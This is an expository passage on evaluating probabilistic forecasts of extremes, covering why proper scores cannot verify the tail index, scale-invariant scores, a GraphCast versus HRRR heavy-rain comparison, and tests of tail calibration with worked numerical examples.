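Such scores are very noisy at extreme levels. In the running example, a forecaster who correctly reports the 99.9% quantile (36.5) and the expected shortfall (50.7) gets a penalty of about 4.6 on a day with a loss below 36.5, but about 285 on a day with a loss of 50.7. Over 3,000 days, the forecaster's score would depend almost entirely on the three or so largest losses.

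### Why no proper score can verify the tail index

A forecaster might hope that with enough data, a good average score would guarantee the right kind of tail. Brehmer and Strokorb proved that it does not, whichever proper score we use. Let G be the true distribution and H one with a heavier tail. Consider the forecast

F = (1 − λ)G + λH

where λ is a small positive number. However small λ is, H eventually dominates, so F has the tail index of H.

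Write S(F, G) for the expected penalty of forecast F when G is true. If the mixture F were true, a proper score would favour F over G, so

(1 − λ)S(F, G) + λS(F, H) ≤ (1 − λ)S(G, G) + λS(G, H)

If H were true, it would favour H over F, so S(F, H) is at least S(H, H). Substituting this and rearranging gives

S(F, G) − S(G, G) ≤ [λ/(1 − λ)] × [S(G, H) − S(H, H)]

The last bracket does not depend on λ. We can therefore bring the expected penalty of F as close as we like to that of the true distribution by making λ small enough, even though F still has the wrong tail index.

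For example, let G be exponential with σ = 4, let H be generalised Pareto with σ = 4 and γ = 0.5, and let λ be 0.001. The correct forecast has an expected CRPS of 2, and the mixture's is only 0.0000002 higher. But the mixture overstates the probability of an excess above 80 by a factor of about 4,000.

Asking forecasters to report the tail index directly would not help, because no consistent score for it exists. Suppose one did, and compare the reports 0 and 0.5 in this example. The report 0 would have the lower expected penalty when λ = 0, and the report 0.5 would when λ = 1. Expected penalties change continuously with λ, so the two reports would tie somewhere in between. But the true tail index is 0.5 for every positive λ, so the report 0.5 should have the lower expected penalty there. The same argument applies to the upper limit of a distribution. Scoring further quantities alongside expected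 shortfall solves the problem for expected shortfall, but Brehmer and Strokorb show that, under mild conditions, this does not work for the tail index.

Perhaps a forecast could fool one score but not a whole set of them. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, showed that this does not lead to a useful ranking. Suppose that for every forecast with a heavier tail than G, some score in the set gives a penalty at least ε higher than that of G. The inequality above then means that for any such H, some score in the set has

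S(G, H) − S(H, H) ≥ ε(1 − λ)/λ

Since λ can be arbitrarily small, the penalties in the set for forecasting G when H is true have no upper bound. The set could separate forecasts with the right tail from those with the wrong one, but it could not rank the imperfect forecasts. The proposed alternative is therefore to check the calibration of the tail.

Ólafsdóttir and colleagues object that the argument is not specific to extremes. Mixing a tiny share of another distribution into a forecast can also give it any variance while hardly changing its expected score, yet nobody concludes that scores are useless for ordinary forecasts. If a sample of n observations is unlikely to contain any from the extra component, no method can detect that component from the data alone. The objection is fair, but the problem is more serious for extremes because their forecasters extrapolate into the region that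 the data do not cover.

Despite the negative result, proper scores still work for comparing forecasts at finite thresholds. Given enough observations, they can show which of two forecasts better predicts how often a river passes 5 metres, or better estimates a fixed high quantile. Brehmer and Strokorb accept that users often need such quantities, and that the tail index is mainly a means of obtaining them. Sample size still limits these comparisons in practice, as *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) also warns.

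In *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of extremes using continuous ranked probability score distributions* (2019), Taillardat and colleagues treat the CRPS as a random quantity and study its whole distribution, rather than only its average, when observations are very large. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues find the idea useful but do not see how to turn it into a general rule for ranking forecasts.

### Comparing places with different scales

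Forecasters often average scores over many places. The CRPS has the units of the observations, so places with larger extremes count for more in the average. Suppose the excesses of a stream are exponential with σ = 0.2 metres and those of a large river are exponential with σ = 2 metres, and a forecaster overestimates both scales by 50%. The error raises the expected CRPS by 0.01 metres for the stream and 0.1 metres for the river. The forecaster can therefore improve the average more by concentrating on the river, even if people by the stream have built their houses for its smaller floods.

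Ólafsdóttir and colleagues address this with a scaled version of the threshold-weighted CRPS. Let X and X′ be independent draws from the forecast, and replace every value below the threshold r by r. Let D(y) be the average distance between X and the outcome y after this replacement, and D the average distance between X and X′. The score, written as a penalty, is

D(y)/D + ½ log D

Dividing by D removes the units, and the logarithm stops forecasters from lowering their penalty by making D too large. If we apply the score to the excesses alone, the 50% error raises the penalty by 0.069 for both the stream and the river.

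A score is locally tail-scale invariant if, among observations above a high threshold, it gives a small relative error in the forecast the same penalty whatever the scale. The scaled score has this property, but the threshold-weighted CRPS does not. The censored likelihood score also has it and is expected to be the most powerful of these scores, but it requires a predictive density. The scaled score needs only simulated values from the forecast, which are often all that a complicated model provides.

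The scores were tested on simulated water levels for two of the Great Lakes, with scales of 0.395 metres for Michigan-Huron and 0.175 metres for Superior. One model had the right scale for Michigan-Huron and a scale 50% too large for Superior, and the other had the reverse. Neither model should rank higher overall, but the threshold-weighted CRPS strongly favoured the one that was right for Michigan-Huron, the lake with the larger scale. The scaled score ranked each model first about half the time, except at high thresholds, where the lakes' different tail indices also affected the result.

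The choice of score can change which model ranks higher on real data too. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues compared two models of particle pollution at 24 sites in northern Italy, one of which used a simpler description of how pollution varies over space and time. For levels above 30 micrograms per cubic metre, the more complex model did slightly better on the threshold-weighted CRPS (0.159 against 0.160), while the simpler one did clearly better on the scaled score (0.50 against 1.17). But for annual rainfall maxima in the northeastern United States, the same model did better on every score that showed a significant difference.

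Scale invariance is not always desirable. An insurer that pays in proportion to the damage may want places with larger losses to count for more.

### An AI weather model and a physical one on heavy rain

Loveday and Hertneky used threshold-weighted scores to compare how well two weather models, GraphCast and the High-Resolution Rapid Refresh (HRRR), forecast heavy rain in the United States. GraphCast is a neural network trained on past weather, with grid points 0.25 degrees (roughly 25 km) apart. Its forecasts came from an existing archive, in which each run started from the initial conditions of an American global model. HRRR simulates the physics of the atmosphere on a 3 km grid.

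The comparison used 973 forecasts from each model, issued between January 2022 and August 2024, after GraphCast's training data ended. The forecasts covered rainfall in six-hour periods up to 48 hours ahead, and the observations came from rain gauges at weather stations. The score gave weight 1 to levels above the local 99th percentile of six-hour rainfall and 0 to lower levels. The comparison included all cases, even dry ones, and so avoided the forecaster's dilemma.

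Both models predict a single amount of rain at each grid point. A detailed model that puts a storm 10 km from its true position is penalised twice, for predicting rain in the wrong place and for missing it in the right one. To reduce this effect, Loveday and Hertneky also treated all the grid values in an area around each station as equally likely, which gives a forecast distribution. They chose areas of about the same size for both models.

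| Forecast for each station | All rainfall (CRPS) | Above the 99th percentile (threshold-weighted CRPS) |
|---|---|---|
| One grid point from each model | HRRR better for the first 24 hours, then mixed | GraphCast better throughout |
| About 21 × 27 km (63 HRRR points, 1 GraphCast point) | HRRR better throughout | HRRR better only at short range |
| About 63 × 81 km (567 HRRR points, 9 GraphCast points) | HRRR better throughout | HRRR better only at short range |

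With the threshold at the 99.9th percentile, HRRR was significantly better in only one case, six hours ahead with the larger area.

GraphCast's better score in the single-point comparison is weak evidence that it predicts heavy rain well. For a single forecast, the threshold-weighted CRPS is the distance between the predicted and observed amounts after raising any amount below the threshold to the threshold. If the chance of passing the threshold is less than half, any forecast below it gets the best expected score. A model that never predicts heavy rain can therefore score well, and GraphCast predicted heavy rain much less often than the gauges recorded it. The comparison over 21 × 27 km instead favours HRRR, because its 63 values can represent uncertainty and GraphCast has only one value there.

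Loveday and Hertneky therefore also corrected each model's rainfall amounts for its typical biases, as an experienced meteorologist might. Above the 99th percentile, HRRR still scored better six hours ahead over areas of both sizes. At lead times of 24 hours or more, GraphCast scored better over the larger area, but the differences were not statistically significant.

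## How can one check that the tail of a forecast is calibrated?

Proper scores rank forecasts, but even the best one may give a flood half the probability it should. A forecast is calibrated if its probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that it rains on about 10% of the days with a 10% forecast of rain. The usual check of calibration averages over all outcomes and can miss serious errors in the tail. Allen and colleagues proposed a separate check for extremes, which can detect such errors if there are enough exceedances.

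### The probability integral transform

The usual check uses the probability integral transform (PIT). If F is the forecast distribution function and y the outcome, the PIT value is F(y), the probability that the forecast gave to values up to y. For example, if a forecast gave 70% probability to temperatures below the one that occurred, the PIT value is 0.7. When the forecasts are right, PIT values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their histogram is flat. A U-shaped histogram means that the forecast distributions are too narrow, so too many outcomes fall at their edges.

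Wrong forecasts can still produce a flat PIT histogram, because their errors can cancel. Suppose the outcome y is always uniform between 0 and 1. Each day a forecaster tosses a coin and issues a uniform distribution either from −1 to 1 or from 0 to 2. The PIT value is (y + 1)/2 with the lower range, which is uniform between 0.5 and 1, and y/2 with the higher range, which is uniform between 0 and 0.5. Together they make a flat histogram. But the true chance of exceeding 0.9 is 10%, while the forecast chance is either 5% or 55%, and averages 30%.

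A bad tail can also go unnoticed in a histogram because extremes are rare. If every forecast gives a 1% chance of exceeding a certain level, all the exceedances in a ten-bar histogram fall in the top tenth of the last bar's range.

### Occurrence and severity

Tail calibration requires two things as the threshold t rises towards the highest possible outcome. Exceedances must occur as often as forecast, and their sizes must fit the forecast distribution of excesses. To check the sizes, Allen and colleagues use the excess PIT. For an outcome y above t, this is

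z = (F(y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t))

which is the position of y within the part of the forecast distribution above t. The conditions are then

P(Y > t) / E[1 − F(t)] → 1 (occurrence)

P(z ≤ u, given Y > t) → u for every u between 0 and 1 (severity)

The expectation E averages over the forecasts, which may differ from day to day. With heavy tails, the forecast and true probabilities that an excess is larger than a fixed size, such as 1 metre, both approach 1 as the threshold rises, so their difference vanishes even if the tails are very different. The excess PIT avoids this problem because it measures each excess relative to the forecast. *Towards Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Events of Interest via Outcome-Conditional Recalibration* (2026) defines the same quantity for any interval of outcomes.

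With real data, the occurrence ratio at a threshold is

(number of exceedances) / (sum of the forecast probabilities of exceedance)

A ratio above 1 means that the forecasts gave exceedances too little probability. The combined ratio checks both conditions together:

R(u) = (number of exceedances with z ≤ u) / (sum of the forecast probabilities of exceedance)

R(u) should follow the diagonal when plotted against u, and at u = 1 it equals the occurrence ratio. Suppose that the forecast probabilities add up to 50, that 60 exceedances occur, and that 24 of them have z ≤ 0.5. The occurrence ratio is 1.2, so exceedances were more frequent than forecast. They also tended to be larger than forecast, since only 40% of them fell in the lower half of the forecast distribution of excesses. Yet R(0.5) is 24/50 = 0.48, close to its target of 0.5, because the two errors nearly cancel. Plotting the two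 conditions separately as well helps to reveal such errors.

### Why both conditions are needed

The alarmist in the earlier scoring example forecast a 50% chance of exceeding a level when the true chance was 5%, but had the right distribution of excesses. That forecast passes the severity check, but its occurrence ratio is 0.1.

The misinformed forecaster of Allen and colleagues has the opposite fault. Each day has its own rate Δ, drawn from a gamma distribution with mean 1 and variance γ, and the outcome is exponential with that rate. The forecaster also issues an exponential distribution, but draws its rate independently from the same gamma distribution, as if issuing the forecast for another day. Averaged over days, the forecast and true probabilities of exceeding t are both (1 + γt)^(−1/γ), so the occurrence ratio is 1 at every threshold. But high outcomes come mostly from days with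 a low rate, when excesses are large, and the forecaster does not know which days those are.

The table compares this forecaster with three others for γ = 1/4 and t = 10, a level that 0.67% of outcomes exceed. The ideal forecaster knows each day's rate. Every day, the climatological forecaster issues the long-run distribution of outcomes, which is generalised Pareto with γ = 1/4 and σ = 1. The extremist knows the rate but makes the scale of its forecast 40% too large.

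| Forecaster | Occurrence ratio | Exceedances in the lower half of the forecast excesses |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1 | 50% |
| Climatological | 1 | 50% |
| Misinformed | 1 | 21% |
| Extremist | 0.40 | 62% |

At t = 100, only about 3% of exceedances are in the lower half of the misinformed forecaster's excess distribution.

The climatological forecaster passes both checks but is much less useful than the ideal one. The true chance of exceeding 10 is 8.2% when Δ = 0.25 and 0.005% when Δ = 1. The ideal forecaster reports these figures, while the climatological forecaster reports 0.67% in both cases. Calibration is therefore a minimum requirement. Among calibrated forecasts, the more informative one is better, and a proper score at a finite threshold can help to identify it.

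Forecasts can pass both checks even when every one of them is wrong. In another example from Allen and colleagues, a coin toss sets each forecast's probabilities of exceeding high levels to either 1.5 or 0.5 times the true ones. The probabilities are right on average and the forecast excesses are also right, so the forecasts pass. Separating the days with high forecast probabilities from those with low ones reveals the error, because the occurrence ratio is 2/3 in the high group and 2 in the low group. Grouping days by known conditions, such as the season, works the same way and also detects the climatological forecaster. However, each group then has fewer exceedances.

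### When the check comes down to γ and σ

If the forecast is the same every day, the occurrence condition is sufficient, because if the forecast and true exceedance probabilities agree at all high thresholds, the distributions of excesses also agree. This is the strict form of tail equivalence that Padoan and Rizzelli proved for plug-in forecasts.

For forecasts that vary, Allen and colleagues give conditions under which tail calibration depends only on getting the two parameters right. The excesses of the outcomes and of the forecasts must both approach a generalised Pareto form with the same upper limit. The forecast scale may change with the threshold but not from day to day. If the occurrence ratio also tends to 1, the forecasts are tail calibrated exactly when their γ equals the true γ and the ratio of their scale to the true scale tends to 1.

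The condition on the scale matters because a changing scale can make the long-run distribution of the outcomes heavier-tailed than the individual forecasts. The ideal forecaster above issues an exponential distribution every day, with γ = 0, and is calibrated even though the long-run distribution has γ = 1/4. Similarly, a bank that adjusts its forecasts for volatility can correctly use a lower γ than a fit to the raw losses would give.

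### Heavy rain in central Europe

Allen and colleagues applied the check to rainfall forecasts issued one day ahead for 112 stations in central Europe in 2017 and 2018, a total of 81,548 forecast–observation pairs. They used thresholds of 5, 10 and 15 mm, roughly the 97th, 99th and 99.5th percentiles of earlier measurements, and compared four methods:

- the 51 simulations of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), used as they were
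- a smoothed version of those simulations, based on a logistic distribution
- a statistical correction of the simulations that also used a logistic distribution
- the same correction with a generalised extreme value distribution

The raw simulations were badly calibrated in the tail, and more so at higher thresholds. Smoothing improved the tail but seemed to worsen overall calibration. The logistic correction gave good overall calibration, but its tail was much too light. Allen and colleagues judged only the generalised extreme value version to be calibrated both overall and in the tail. But the logistic version's average CRPS was about 1% better, so a forecaster choosing between the two by that score would have picked the one with the miscalibrated tail.

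They tested occurrence with a binomial test and severity with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which uses the largest gap between the observed distribution of the excess PIT values and the diagonal. At 10 and 15 mm, every other method had p-values of practically zero on both tests. The table shows the results for the generalised extreme value version. The number of exceedances is estimated from the percentiles, and the last column gives the smallest gap at which the severity test rejects at the 5% level.

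| Threshold | Exceedances | p-value, severity | p-value, occurrence | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mm | about 2,400 | 0.00 | 0.59 | 0.03 |
| 10 mm | about 800 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 15 mm | about 400 | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

The tests reject calibration of severity at 5 and 10 mm and of occurrence at 15 mm. The good severity result at 15 mm may mean that the fit improves further out, as the theory allows, but the test is weaker there because it has a sixth as many exceedances as at 5 mm. A p-value of 0.04 is weak evidence when it is one of six. All the tests assume independent pairs, but one storm can wet many stations, so the p-values are probably too small. The generalised extreme value version is clearly the best of the four, but the evidence that it is tail calibrated is mixed.

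In a supplementary analysis with a separate high threshold for each station, the excess PIT values were not uniform for any of three methods, and the corrected forecasts had too light a tail. It is unclear whether the three methods include the generalised extreme value version.

### Training a model to have a calibrated tail

Forecasting models usually learn by minimising a score such as the CRPS, which is not very sensitive to the tail, so their calibration there can depend on chance. In *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) trained the same neural network 100 times on wind speeds at 124 British weather stations, changing only the random elements of the training. The networks had nearly the same CRPS and overall calibration, but above 12.5 metres per second some were reasonably well calibrated and others were badly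 miscalibrated.

They then added a penalty for tail miscalibration to the CRPS. The penalty is the average distance between the diagonal and a curve that, like R(u), combines occurrence and severity. It is zero for the true distribution, so with enough data it does no harm if the model can represent that distribution. If the model cannot, the penalty shifts the fit towards a better tail but makes the forecast worse in some other respect. An alternative is to add the threshold-weighted CRPS. The table shows how each addition changed the results on later data, compared with training on the CRPS alone. Lower values are better in every column.

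| Model | Added to the CRPS | Tail miscalibration | Overall miscalibration | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Tail penalty | −65% | +187% | +4.8% |
| | Threshold-weighted CRPS | −45% | +14% | +0.1% |
| Neural network | Tail penalty | −2% | +16% | +0.1% |
| | Threshold-weighted CRPS | −49% | −10% | +0.1% |
| Generative network | Tail penalty | −57% | +42% | +1.0% |
| | Threshold-weighted CRPS | −49% | −1% | +0.2% |

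The linear model's overall miscalibration rose by 187%, but it was small to begin with, and in absolute terms the model's tail calibration improved by more than its overall calibration worsened. Even so, the threshold-weighted CRPS seems the better default, since it roughly halved tail miscalibration in all three models with almost no drawback. Penalising only the severity error was a mistake, because it made the excess PIT values more uniform but every other measure much worse.

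The threshold of 12.5 metres per second is only about the 97.5th percentile of wind speeds. Wessel and colleagues wanted to study higher thresholds but had too little data.

A forecaster who cannot retrain a model can still correct its output. *Post-Hoc Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Predictions Above an Operational Threshold* (Shahroudi and Kull, 2026) uses past forecasts and outcomes to adjust the probability of exceeding a fixed threshold and, separately, the distribution above it. On eight standard data sets, with thresholds at the 90th percentile, this reduced the average tail miscalibration of a neural network from 17.4 to 13.6 percentage points. Training with a tail penalty reduced it to 15.0.

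The correction is less suitable for levels beyond the data. It gives 90% of the weight to the observed excess PIT values and 10% to the original forecast. Above the highest of these values, only the original forecast contributes, so the correction cuts the conditional probability of more extreme outcomes to a tenth of its original value. The error in the estimated adjustment to the excesses also shrinks only in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the number of exceedances. In simulations with very few exceedances, the correction could make calibration worse unless Shahroudi and Kull weakened it to account for the small sample.

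### How little a few exceedances can show

Suppose a forecaster gives a level a 0.1% chance of being exceeded each day. Over ten years, we should expect about 3.7 exceedances if the forecast is right and 7.3 if the true chance is 0.2%. When the forecast is right, seven or more exceedances occur in 8% of ten-year periods and eight or more in 3%, so a test at the 5% level can reject the forecast as too low only after eight. When the true chance is 0.2%, eight or more occur in 45% of ten-year periods, so the test fails to reject a forecast that halves the risk more often than not.

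Overstated risk is even harder to detect. If the true chance is 0.05%, the forecast fails the test only if there are no exceedances, which has a probability of 16%. A 90% chance of detecting that a forecast is half the true value requires about 36 years of data. These figures assume independent days, and clustering makes errors harder to detect.

Checking the forecast severity of exceedances takes even more data. With four exceedances, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejects at the 5% level only if the largest gap between the empirical and forecast distribution functions is above 0.62. Suppose the true excesses follow a generalised Pareto distribution with γ = 0.25 and σ = 4, and the forecaster uses an exponential distribution with the same mean. The forecast then understates the probability of an excess above 50 by a factor of about 40, but the largest gap between the two distribution functions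 is only 0.067. An even chance of detecting that gap takes up to about 400 exceedances, or 1,100 years of daily data if the daily probability of an exceedance is 0.1%.

### Lower thresholds, more places and continuous checks

The simplest way to get more exceedances is to test at a lower threshold. A level with a 5% chance of being exceeded each day is exceeded about 183 times in ten years, which is enough to detect a twofold error almost with certainty. But a forecast can be right at that level and wrong further out. In the running example, the alternative fit with γ = 0.35 and σ = 3.68 has the correct 5% chance of exceeding 10, and its largest severity gap is only 0.016. It could take about 7,000 exceedances, or 380 years of daily data, to have an even chance of detecting that gap. Testing at a low threshold can reveal a bad fit there, but extrapolating to higher levels still relies on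 extreme value theory.

Pooling stations provides more exceedances to check without lowering the threshold. A hundred stations, each with a 0.1% daily chance of an exceedance, should have about 365 exceedances in ten years. However, if each heatwave or storm affects 20 of them, the record contains only about 18 separate events. Pooling can also hide errors that cancel, such as forecasts that are too high in the mountains and too low on the coast.

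Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, pooled forecasts for all the world's land in 2022. They counted a temperature as a record if it was higher than any from 1979 to 2017 for the same place, month and hour. The table gives the occurrence ratios for records forecast three days ahead.

| Forecast | Occurrence ratio for records |
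|---|---|
| WeatherNext2 (AI model) | about 0.97 |
| WeatherGen (AI model) | about 0.95 |
| ECMWF physical model | 1.48 |
| ECMWF physical model, statistically corrected | 0.72 |

The physical model gave records too little probability, and the statistical correction gave them too much. Both AI models had values close to 1, and the sizes of their forecast excesses were also reliable. This is encouraging evidence about levels above a local record, but each record had to exceed only about 1,200 earlier values. In a steady climate, such records would be roughly one-in-1,000 events, so the test provides little evidence about much rarer ones.

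The data held 795,818 records, but many occurred close together in time and place. The researchers therefore calculated the uncertainty of their scores by resampling blocks of five consecutive days, which keeps together all the events worldwide from those days but leaves only 73 blocks in a year. Which events count as records also depends on the choice of observations. A second standard data set had 622,799 records for the same year, and only 317,268 appeared in both. Measurement errors that hardly affect an average can determine whether a value counts as a record.

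Forecasters can also test calibration continuously instead of waiting for a fixed date. Allen and colleagues suggest extending to tails a sequential method that Arnold and colleagues developed for ordinary calibration in 2023. The method works like a bet against the forecast. Suppose we test a forecast that gives a 0.1% chance of an exceedance each day against the alternative of 0.2%. We start with a stake of 1 and multiply it by 2 after each day with an exceedance and by 0.998/0.999 after each day without one. If the forecast is right, the expected stake never grows, and the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The risk of a false alarm therefore stays within 5% even if we check the stake every day and reject the forecast as soon as it reaches 20.

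Five exceedances in the first year would bring the stake to about 22, above the required 20. But if the true chance of an exceedance is 0.2%, reaching 20 takes more than 21 years on average. The method can stop early when a forecast is badly wrong, but smaller errors still take a long time to detect because extremes are rare.
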